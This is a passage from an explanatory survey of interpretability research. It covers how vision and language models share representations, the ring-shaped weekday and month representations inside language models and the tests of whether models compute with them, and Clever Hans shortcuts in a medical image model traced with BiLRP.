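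The score stayed stable when k was fixed at 1% of the pool. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models also fell much less in the larger pools than scores for vision-language pairs. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. On this reading, the neighbourhoods that remain after calibration are fairly coarse.

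They also found that the rise with capability levels off for recent language models when capability is measured with reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that this relationship depends partly on the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between shared neighbours and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with WIT's short, noisy captions. It was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, both before and after calibration. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with shared neighbours.

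Herbst and colleagues also provide a reference point for the score of 0.16 that Huh and colleagues couldn't interpret. On WIT, their best match between a vision model and a language model scored 0.143. Two vision models reached 0.538, and two language models about 0.5. A score of 0.16 is far above the chance level of 0.01, but well below the agreement between models that process the same type of input.

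### Using a score to check a plot

A raw similarity score can't confirm a plot without a baseline. Suppose t-SNE plots of two models show the same clusters, and the CKA between the original vectors is 0.8. If shuffling the items also gives about 0.8, the score doesn't support the match. If shuffling gives 0.05, the models share structure, but not necessarily the clusters in the plots. When Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on a large set of photographs, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. A high score can therefore reflect a few broad differences between items and give little evidence about finer groups.

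The measure also has to match the claim. To test a claim about which items are neighbours, a researcher can use mutual neighbours, with k smaller than the clusters in question. A claim about how far apart the clusters are needs a score that depends on distances, such as CKA or RSA. The shuffled data should go through the same preprocessing and search over layers as the real data, and researchers can score a pair of models known to be similar to see what a high score looks like.

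## The circle of weekdays in language models

In some plots of a language model's internal activity, the days of the week form a ring in calendar order. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They then changed the activity inside two models to see whether the models' answers changed. As far as they knew, they were the first to show that a circular representation of a concept affects a language model's output.

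The finding mattered because it conflicted with the strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a language model represents each concept as a single direction. The further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A ring needs at least two directions, and none of them represents a particular day.

### Finding the ring with a sparse autoencoder

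A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a vector of activity as a sum of a few vectors from a large collection, the dictionary. From the activity x, an encoder matrix E computes a score for every dictionary element, and a function called ReLU sets negative scores to zero. A decoder matrix D multiplies each element by its score and adds up the results. Training minimises

‖x − D · ReLU(E x)‖² + λ · (number of non-zero scores)

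over many vectors. The first term favours an accurate reconstruction, and the second favours using few elements. In practice, a smoother penalty replaces the count so that the network can learn by small adjustments. For Mistral 7B, whose activity has 4,096 dimensions, Engels and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 elements on more than a billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Two dictionary elements could describe every point on a ring, but nearly every point would need both, which the penalty discourages. The autoencoder does better with many elements spread around the ring, because each point then needs only the nearest few. Neighbouring elements on the ring have a high cosine similarity, so Engels and colleagues could look for rings in three steps:

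1. Group the dictionary elements by cosine similarity. For Mistral, they linked each element to the two most similar ones, dropped links below 0.5 and treated each connected set as a cluster.
2. Reconstruct the model's activity on ordinary text using only the elements of one cluster. This removes everything else that the activity represents.
3. Run PCA on the reconstructions and look for shapes.

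The researchers inspected about 500 of 1,000 clusters for GPT-2 and about 2,000 of 2,700 for Mistral. In GPT-2, they found rings for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral, they found rings for days and months but nothing else as clear. The rings were usually easiest to see in the plane of the second and third components. The first component measured the overall strength of the activity, which also set the radius of the ring, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

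The search may have missed other curved shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders often break a curve into fragments. Some elements respond to one short stretch, and others overlap. Elements that belong to the same curve need not point in similar directions, so grouping them by cosine similarity can fail. Bhalla and colleagues instead look for elements that tend to be active together or to exclude one another.

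### Can the ring be split into simpler features?

A two-dimensional plot may only show two unrelated one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation of the axes splits it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are for place names, or never active together, like separate indicators for different breeds of dog. A ring cannot be split in either way. Its two coordinates depend on each other, because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, and no straight line passes through most of the points.

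Two indices measure this. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates across 1,000 rotations, and it is 0 if they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits in a narrow straight band. In a test on artificial data, the band contained 64% of the points for a feature that was probably a mixture and 18% for one that probably wasn't.

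Engels and colleagues combined the indices to rank all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters. The days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. A different way of combining the indices put the months at 105th. The indices help to narrow the search, but many clusters without a recognisable shape also score highly. They also use the positions of the points but not their labels, so a ring with the days in a scrambled order would get the same score.

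### Moving a day to another place on the ring

For the interventions, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with every combination of a day and a number from one to seven. A second set combined each month with a number from one to twelve. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday problems and 143 of the 144 month problems correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about what random guessing would give, so a model can have both rings without being able to do the arithmetic.

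The intervention on Mistral and Llama works like this:

1. Record the activity at the token for the day in every prompt, at one layer of the network, and reduce it to five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map from these five numbers to two, called a circular probe. It should place day number α as close as possible to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).
3. Take a prompt about one day, such as Monday, and replace its position on the ring with that of another, such as Thursday.
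4. Set the rest of the activity at that token to its average over all prompts, so that it no longer identifies the original day.
5. Let the model finish, and compare its scores for the original answer and for the answer that would be right for the new day.

The scores are logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities. Engels and colleagues subtracted the new answer's logit from the original answer's and averaged over all interventions, so a negative result means the new answer scored higher on average. In the early layers, changing the position on the ring worked almost as well as replacing all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five components. The effect faded in later layers because the model had by then copied the day to the last token of the prompt.

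The circular probe is weaker evidence for a ring than it may seem, because it is fitted to a circle. Seven points can differ in at most six directions, and the probe can use five. If the days had no circular arrangement and the five components varied only with the day, the best linear map would still reproduce 5/6 of the variance of a perfect circle on average.

A second experiment largely avoids this problem. Engels and colleagues fitted the circle only within the plane they had already found by clustering the autoencoder's elements, where the weekday prompts formed a clear ring. By the same calculation, a random arrangement in a plane would account for just 2/6 of the variance. Intervening in this plane at layer 8 of Mistral gave an average logit difference of −2.01, which makes the new answer about 7.5 times as probable as the original. The ordinary probe gave −2.58. The autoencoder's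 plane worked better in other layers. When the researchers applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the ordinary one had almost no effect (0.029), but the one based on the autoencoder gave −2.32.

They also moved the activity to points inside and outside the ring. Mistral's top answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle represents the day. When they added phrases such as "very early on Monday" to the text, the activity shifted towards the neighbouring day. They took this as a sign that the ring is continuous, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) conclude in *Spokes, not a Ring* that it behaves more like seven separate states.

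### Could PCA have drawn the ring?

PCA can produce smooth curves from random walks, but these curves are open because the first component places the two ends of the walk at opposite extremes. In a ring of weekdays, Sunday has to be next to Monday.

Another possibility is that the seven days have unrelated vectors. Seven scattered points can still look roughly like a ring when PCA projects them onto a plane, but their order would be random. Seven items have 5,040 possible orders, and 14 of these match the calendar, because the ring can start at any day and run in either direction. The chance of calendar order is therefore 1 in 360. The researchers could choose the clearest of the six planes formed by pairs of the four components, which raises the chance to at most 1 in 60. For 12 months, the chance in a single plane is about 1 in 20 million. PCA has no access to the calendar, so the order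 of the items is strong evidence that the ring exists in the vectors. In Mistral's plots, some words that the researchers weren't looking for also fell in sensible places, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

Engels and colleagues computed the separability and mixture indices on PCA projections, so those indices don't help with this question. A better check is to measure the distances between the original vectors. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, used RSA to compare those distances with the distances between days around a circle. The correlations for two large models were 0.59 (Gemma-31B) and 0.77 (Qwen-27B). This calculation doesn't use PCA, so PCA can't have caused the result.

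Plotting only two PCA components made the ring look flatter than it is. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) scaled Mistral's vectors for days and months to the same length and plotted them on three components. Both rings bent up and down along the third.

### A ring from word counts

A ring that really exists in the vectors may still come from simple regularities in text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. January and February, for example, occur together about as often as November and December do. They prove that this is enough to produce a ring in word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector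 and learn only from how often words occur together.

Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j appear within a few words of each other. The model's training depends on the table

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)),

which is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. Training arranges the vectors so that their dot products approximate this table. As with the random walk, the eigenvectors of the table of dot products then give the shape that PCA will show.

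The four seasons make a small example. Suppose that M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the table is

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it, shifted one place to the right. Multiplying the table by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. So is (0, 1, 0, −1). The two eigenvectors are the values of cosine and sine at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Using the first for the horizontal axis and the second for the vertical axis puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons form a ring in the right order.

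Of the other two eigenvectors, centring removes (1, 1, 1, 1), which has eigenvalue 2. The remaining one, (1, −1, 1, −1), has eigenvalue 0.4. It raises spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter, which bends the ring into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found the same saddle for months, and a two-dimensional plot does not show this kind of bend.

The reasoning holds for any number of items, n. Take a wave cos(θt), where t is the position in the cycle. The items s steps ahead of t and s steps behind it have the same entry in the table, and their values add up to

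cos(θ(t + s)) + cos(θ(t − s)) = 2 cos(θs) cos(θt).

Every such pair contributes a multiple of cos(θt), so multiplying by the table gives back the same wave times a constant. The wave also has to repeat after n steps, so θ must be 2πk/n for a whole number k. The same argument works for sines. In a perfect cycle, the cosine and sine explain equal shares of the variance, whereas a random walk's first component explains four times as much as its second. Comparing the first two shares is one way to tell a cycle from a random walk.

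The ring appears in the first two components if the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. This happens when M falls off steadily as the interval grows, and Karkada and colleagues found that for months it falls off roughly exponentially. They trained word vectors on 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, and the months formed a ring much like the one inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. The word vector for "May", which is also a verb, was so far out of place that they left it out when computing the components. In Gemma, this distortion faded from layer to layer if the prompt made clear that the word was a month.

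The ring doesn't depend on the months occurring together. Karkada and colleagues set M to zero for every pair of months, which removes all information about how often they co-occur. Vectors of 1,000 dimensions, learned from the remaining data on 25,000 words, still placed the months in order around a ring. Other seasonal words make this possible. "Ski", for instance, occurs more often with December than with August, which helps to place both months. In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to recover the ring, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

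Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a ring of months without training any model. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text and ran PCA on the 12 columns for the months. An autoencoder that compressed the same data to 1,000 dimensions also learned a ring. Cyclic statistics don't always produce a ring. When Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders on 12 artificial features with a cyclic pattern, only the autoencoders with fewer than six dimensions learned one. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with 12, each feature had its own direction.

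The theory's proofs cover only word embeddings, and the evidence for language models is experimental. The proofs also assume that M has no negative eigenvalues, which isn't true of real text, so the theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes. Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and US states but not weekdays. The same argument would apply to weekdays if their co-occurrence depends mostly on the interval between them, though the pair Saturday and Sunday may be an exception.

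If the account is right, the ring comes from a cyclic pattern in text, so it is neither a projection artefact nor evidence of a calendar calculation. Word embedding models have the ring even though they do no calendar arithmetic. The pattern in text would also explain why GPT-2 has rings that don't help it with the weekday problems. Researchers need evidence from interventions to show that a model calculates with its ring.

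### Chords and stars

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the proof from cycles to any finite group of symmetries and to some continuous ones, such as rotations of a sphere. They first repeated the result for the months of the year on a smaller text of 17 million words. The first four components matched the predicted waves with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels.

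They also tested the theory on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposing or inverting both chords in a pair barely changes how often they occur together. The theory predicts two interleaved rings, one of major and one of minor chords, and the chord vectors matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The order around the rings is the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory.

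For stars and constellations, the theory predicts a sphere with finer waves over its surface. Storan and colleagues found this pattern in five of seven language models. It also appeared, more weakly, in vectors based on four stargazing guides. But a general text 130 times as long showed no sign that co-occurrence followed positions in the sky.

### Comparing RSA with other measures

David and Fomin found rings that the statistics of the training text can't explain. They told models to use a new, random order of weekdays, and recorded the activity at the end of the prompt. They averaged this activity over many questions to get one vector per day, then used RSA to compare the distances between the vectors with a ring in the new order and a ring in the normal one. Over ten random orders, the distances in Gemma-31B had an average correlation of 0.87 with the new ring and −0.03 with the normal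 one. The arrangement of the days therefore depends on the prompt as well as on what the model learned in training.

Because most researchers in this field rely on PCA plots and probes, David and Fomin checked whether RSA agrees with other measures:

| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PCA planarity | How rarely the ring crosses itself in a plot | Rank correlation of 0.93 with RSA across eight models |
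| Behaviour | How often the model correctly names the next item in the new order | Rank correlation of 0.83 with RSA across eight models |
| Persistent homology | Whether the vectors surround a hole | For Gemma-31B, a loop 11.5 times as persistent as in random points for an imposed ring, and 2.0 times for an imposed tree |

Persistent homology links all points within some distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records the range of distances over which a hole stays open. The paper also counts a fitted circular probe among the measures that agree. It supports this by noting that RSA finds rings for the same concepts as earlier work, but it doesn't give a correlation.

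RSA also changed little between the plots and the full vectors for Gemma-31B. In one random order, it was 0.81 in two dimensions, 0.85 in three and 0.82 in the full space. For Qwen-27B, it fell from 0.78 in two dimensions to 0.65 in the full space, so the two-dimensional plot made that ring look somewhat cleaner than it was.

David and Fomin describe the measures as independent, but RSA, planarity and persistent homology all start from the same kind of averaged vectors, at most 12 per concept and from a single layer. An error in those vectors could affect all three. The persistent homology test also used unrelated nouns that the prompt had arranged in a ring, not weekdays. Behaviour is the most independent measure, because it comes from the models' answers. But the correlation of 0.83 is based on only eight models, and larger models tend to have both clearer rings and better answers. David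 and Fomin acknowledge that the agreement is not independent of this trend. A stronger test would compare prompts within one model, to see whether it makes more mistakes when its ring is less clear.

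## Whether the model computes with the weekday circle

The ring of weekdays exists in the original vectors, and patterns in text can explain how it got there, but neither fact shows what a model does with it. Researchers have made four different claims about the same shape:

| Claim | What it means for weekdays | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The points lie in a ring | The average vectors for the seven days follow calendar order around a loop | Strong, in several models |
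| The ring affects behaviour | Moving the activity from one day's place to another's changes the answer to match | Strong |
| The ring is continuous | A point between Monday and Tuesday also has a meaning, such as Monday evening | Mostly negative |
| The model computes by rotating around the ring | For "three days after Friday", the model moves the activity three-sevenths of the way round | Negative, from a detailed study of one model |

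None of the last three claims follows from the first. Gupta and colleagues also checked the first claim without using a projection. For every ring they fitted, they found the shortest round trip through the seven average vectors, using distances in the original space, and it always visited the days in calendar order.

### Steering along a fitted curve

Engels and colleagues had already changed a model's answers by moving its activity from one day to another. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, also moved it through the gaps between days. They asked Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activity at the last token, just before the answer, at layer 28 of 32. Their procedure had four steps:

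1. Project the vectors onto up to 64 principal components, and average the vectors of all questions with the same correct answer. This gives seven average vectors, one per answer.
2. Fit a periodic cubic spline through them. This is a closed curve made of one cubic piece between each pair of neighbouring days, joined smoothly, and it passes exactly through all seven averages.
3. Fit a second curve to the model's answers. Each answer is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. Taking square roots first makes ordinary distance a sensible measure of how much two such lists differ.
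4. Move the activity from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line, and record the model's answers over 16 questions.

Steering along the curve moved probability smoothly from each day to the next. On the way from Monday to Thursday, for example, the model's answer became Tuesday and then Wednesday. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. The researchers also added up the distances between the answers and the second curve over the whole path. The total was 0.34 for steering along the curve and 0.93 for the straight line. For months it was 0.36 and 1.09.

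They then worked backwards, choosing a path along the curve of answers and having an optimiser search for activity that would produce it. The search started from a straight line but ended much nearer the fitted curve, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for the straight line.

These experiments show that the activity at layer 28 controls the answer, but the comparison with straight lines is not entirely fair. Straight-line steering replaced the whole vector, while steering along the curve replaced only the principal components and kept the rest of the original vector. Some of the strange answers may come from that difference.

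Wurgaft and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves. Any two closed curves that pass through the same seven days in the same order at roughly equal intervals would show a high correlation, because distances along both are roughly proportional to the number of days in between.

The seven weekday points do not determine what lies between them, and the spline fills the gaps whether or not the model ever produces activity there. Bhalla and colleagues, who also saw smooth changes when steering between neighbouring days, acknowledge that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

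### Base-10 addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. A model that calculated by rotation would instead make half a turn around the ring of months.

The model's mistakes suggest that it doesn't compute with the circle. If it did, crossing from December to January should be no harder than any other step. But the model answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, and only 55% when it was more. Larger numbers explain part of the drop, but accuracy was only 68% even for sums that passed the end of the year once. For weekdays, accuracy was 95% for sums that stayed within the week and 65% for those that passed the end of it.

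To find where the calculation happens, Feucht and colleagues exchanged parts of the activity between two questions. If h₁ is the vector for one question and h₂ the vector for another, the new vector is

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁),

where the columns of R are a few directions at right angles to one another. This replaces the part of h₁ that lies along those directions and leaves the rest alone. An optimiser chose the directions so that the exchange would transfer a single item. For example, transferring the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

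For weekdays, eight directions were enough. On pairs of questions not used in the search, transferring the day worked 98.7% of the time and transferring the number worked 98.5% of the time. Both results are for the last token at layer 18, just before that layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Just after the MLP, transferring the answer worked 98.3% of the time. The model therefore seems to combine the day and the number in this MLP.

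A circular probe like the one Engels and colleagues used could not reliably find a ring of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25. This suggests the model does not use the ring for the calculation at layer 18. The evidence is weak on its own, because the probe examined only five principal components and could have missed a ring outside them.

Transfers between different tasks are stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the answer part of "six months after August" into a plain addition problem, the model tended to output 14. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but transfers from them produced different numbers. A position on a ring of 12 months cannot distinguish 3 from 15. The transfers gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too high, and never made the model output a month.

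Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, 63% of transfers revealed the correct sum, so in these cases the model had done the addition but failed to convert the result. Transfers in the other direction, from addition into calendar questions, produced the right month, day or hour at least 40% of the time.

### Circles with other periods

Llama does use circles for the addition, but not circles of seven days or 12 months. It places a number n at the angle 2πn/T on each of several circles, where T is the circle's period. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with a period of 10 records the last digit, and the one with a period of 2 records whether the number is odd or even. The number 14 is at 144 degrees on the first and 0 degrees on the second.

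The researchers located these circles using only plain addition problems, then changed the positions on them during calendar questions. On average, the answers shifted to match the new positions, but they had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal, and the intervention failed on some questions.

They traced most of the work at layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in its MLP. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, for calendar questions that add no more than one full cycle and for addition problems with numbers up to 100:

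| Task | Normal | Only the 28 active in this MLP | Only the 28 silenced | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

The second column is a control. Silencing the other 99.8% of the neurons reduced accuracy on the weekday questions only slightly, so disturbing this layer does not always cause the large drop seen in the third column. But accuracy stayed well above chance without the 28 neurons, so the model must have other ways to reach some answers.

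Each neuron works with one of the periods. Two of the neurons handle odd and even numbers, and silencing only those two shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

The evidence is less consistent for weekdays than for months. Sums transferred from weekday questions came out 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5. Feucht and colleagues allowed for this shift after seeing it. When they changed positions on the circles, numbering the days from Saturday as 0 worked best, which would make Monday day 2. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. The neurons are better evidence that the model uses addition for weekdays.

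Base-10 addition is compatible with the experiments of Engels and colleagues. The model can get the day a question mentions from a position on the ring, so changing that position changes the answer, even if the model then converts the day to a number. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. They also did not determine how the model turns the sum back into a day, so it might still use a ring in that step.

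### Why steering looks smooth at layer 28 and step-like at layer 2

Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth changes, which might suggest that the ring is continuous, but Gupta and colleagues saw uneven changes when they moved the activity much earlier in the model, at layer 2. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", moved the activity at the name of the day around the ring in equal steps, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between.

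Researchers call the flat parts of such a response activation plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, studied them in GPT-2 Large by gradually blending the activity for two texts that differed only in the last token. For some pairs, the output stayed close to that of the first text for much of the blend, then switched abruptly to that of the second. The switch was sharper when more layers separated the blending from the measurement. Holding the MLPs' output constant removed the plateaus, but doing the same to attention, which moves information between tokens, had little effect.

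Small effects can add up over many layers. Suppose, for example, that t is the position between Monday (0) and Tuesday (1), and that each layer changes it to 3t² − 2t³. A point at 0.4 moves only to 0.35 after one layer, but to about 0.03 after five. A point at 0.6 moves to 0.65 after one layer and to about 0.97 after five. Steering therefore looks nearly smooth when one layer follows it, and like a step when five do. Real layers are more complicated, but only a few of them come after layer 28. Almost any continuous path through the activity there would change the output gradually, so smooth steering at layer 28 is weak evidence that the points between days mean anything.

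The two studies used different sentences, tokens and layers. Gupta and colleagues ruled out the sentences as the cause by repeating both interventions on the weekday questions, where the contrast remained. They could not fully separate the effect of the layer from that of the token, because at layer 2 the last token does not yet carry the answer, and by layer 22 changing the activity at the day's name no longer affects the answer. But when they steered only at layer 2 and measured the effect at each later layer, the steps became steadily more pronounced, which supports the explanation based on the number of layers.

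### Seven regions of low sensitivity

Plateaus also suggest a test of whether the points between days are normal for the model. If the model normally used the whole ring, those points should be about as stable under small changes as the days themselves. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found regions in which small changes to the activity barely affected the output. These regions were absent in untrained models, and their boundaries became sharper with training and model size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found that activity from real text resisted small changes in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

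Gupta and colleagues measured this with the Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate at layer 28 changes for a small change in each coordinate at layer 2. They took the square root of the sum of its squared entries as the overall sensitivity, and calculated it at 56 angles around the ring and 17 distances from the centre. In Llama, sensitivity was low in seven regions, one at each day, which extended outwards beyond the ring like spokes.

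The size of the effect depends on the model and on the direction of the change. The table shows the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days:

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the differences between days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
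| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The seven regions are clear in the map, but Llama's overall sensitivity is only 12% higher between days than at the days themselves. In GPT-2 XL, the pattern appears only along the ring.

The pattern could have arisen because the names of the days are separate words, and the model has no word for a point between Monday and Tuesday. To test this, Gupta and colleagues recalculated the output with the probability of all weekday names set to zero. The effect shrank substantially, but the seven peaks between the days remained. They also appeared in random sets of other words.

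The method still assumes that activity from real text has low sensitivity. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what causes plateaus or how reliably they identify normal activity. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote all four plateau studies described here, so the assumption needs more support from other groups.

### Looking for something between two days

Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would put the activity between two days. They started with the time of day, which Engels and colleagues had taken as a sign of continuity. If the ring were a continuous record of time, midnight would lie about halfway between two days.

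The researchers gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours. The hour clearly affected the activity, but 99.8% of the variation among the hours' average vectors lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. Within the plane, early hours shifted the activity slightly towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, equivalent to about three hours on a ring of seven equal days, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

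Gupta and colleagues got a clearer answer by changing the model's activity. They used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated which hour the model expected. Moving the activity halfway to the next or previous day changed the expected hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move off the ring, along the direction that separates late from early, changed it by 1.1 hours one way and 1.8 the other. A random move of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore records the time of day, but not as a position on the ring.

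Another possibility is that a point between two days represents uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and with five further sets that used other wordings. As the wording changed, the activity stayed near the spoke of one of the two days and moved towards the centre. If the ring represented uncertainty, the activity would have moved around it from one day to the other. When the sentence favoured neither day, the activity was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day as certain, and the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed.

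Averaging could have hidden this result. If half the sentences lie near Monday and half near Thursday, their average lies between the two, although no sentence does. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by analysing the two groups separately. For neighbouring days, the groups were too close to separate cleanly, so the evidence is better for pairs of days two or three apart.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that the model's certainty varied separately from the day. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, they grouped weekday questions by the size of the number to add, because larger numbers make the model less certain. Each group formed its own ring, and the rings were stacked like a curved cylinder. Steering around a ring still passed through the days in order.

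Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked at 32,799 web page excerpts, each ending with the name of a day. In a two-dimensional plot, these seemed to fill the gaps between days. A point was typically 0.65 times the ring's radius from the average for its day, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days.

Much of this spread came from the preceding text. The researchers replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23, and the points formed seven separate clusters. If the spread had been independent for each day, subtracting the average would have reduced it only to about 0.60. The preceding text had mostly shifted the whole ring without turning it, so the plot showed thousands of shifted rings on top of one another.

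These tests cannot rule out every meaning for the points between days, and they concern a concept with only seven values. Colours vary continuously, so their representations might fill a curve or surface, unlike those of weekdays. Gupta and colleagues leave testing colours to future work.

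## Groups formed for the wrong reason

Two X-rays showing the same disease can be close together in a plot, and true neighbours in the original vectors, mainly because both images carry similar text. A distortion score would show no error in the plot, and a similarity score would show only that the vectors are alike. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. To detect it, they need to know which features of the two images produce the similarity.

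### X-rays matched by their annotations

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found such a case in PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions. They combined X-rays from two sources. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 images from before the pandemic, so none showed COVID-19. A public collection on GitHub supplied 342 with the disease and 193 without. They then trained a linear classifier to detect COVID-19 from PubMedCLIP's vectors.

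The classifier's accuracy on test images was 88.6%, with both classes counted equally. It classified all 45 NIH test images correctly, but gave false alarms for 10 of the 25 GitHub images without COVID-19 (40%). The exact rate is uncertain with so few images, but the contrast between the sources is large.

To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, a method that traces a similarity back to pairs of image regions. In the pairs of COVID-19 X-rays they present, the similarity came from text-like annotations that appeared in both images. The classifier had the same problem because it scores a new image by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. Annotations also counted as evidence against COVID-19, typically when they were in the upper right corner. The annotations in the GitHub images without the disease differed from those in the NIH images, so the classifier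 often grouped these GitHub images with the COVID-19 cases.

A t-SNE plot of the same vectors showed the problem only after the researchers coloured the dots by source, which revealed that the clusters matched the source better than the diagnosis. Someone who didn't already suspect the source would have had no reason to choose those colours. BiLRP can be used without information about where the images came from.

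### Dividing a similarity among pairs of features

BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output among its inputs. LRP works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Each neuron j passes its share of the output, called its relevance R(j), to the neurons below it in proportion to what they contributed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the rule as

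R(i) = Σⱼ [z(i, j) / Σₖ z(k, j)] · R(j),

where z(i, j) is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. If a neuron with a relevance of 8 received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes down 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the values for the pixels add up to the output. Researchers usually display them as a heatmap over the image.

A similarity depends on two items at once. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, therefore designed BiLRP to divide it among pairs of features, one from each item. As a small example, suppose a network describes an X-ray with two numbers. The first is the cloudiness of the lungs plus the amount of text, and the second is twice the amount of text. X-ray A has a cloudiness of 2 and a text value of 1, so its vector is (3, 2). X-ray B has a cloudiness of 1 and a text value of 2, so its vector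 is (3, 4). The dot product is 3 · 3 + 2 · 4 = 17. BiLRP divides it in four steps:

1. Divide each number in A's vector among A's features. The 3 consists of 2 from cloudiness and 1 from text, and the 2 comes entirely from text.
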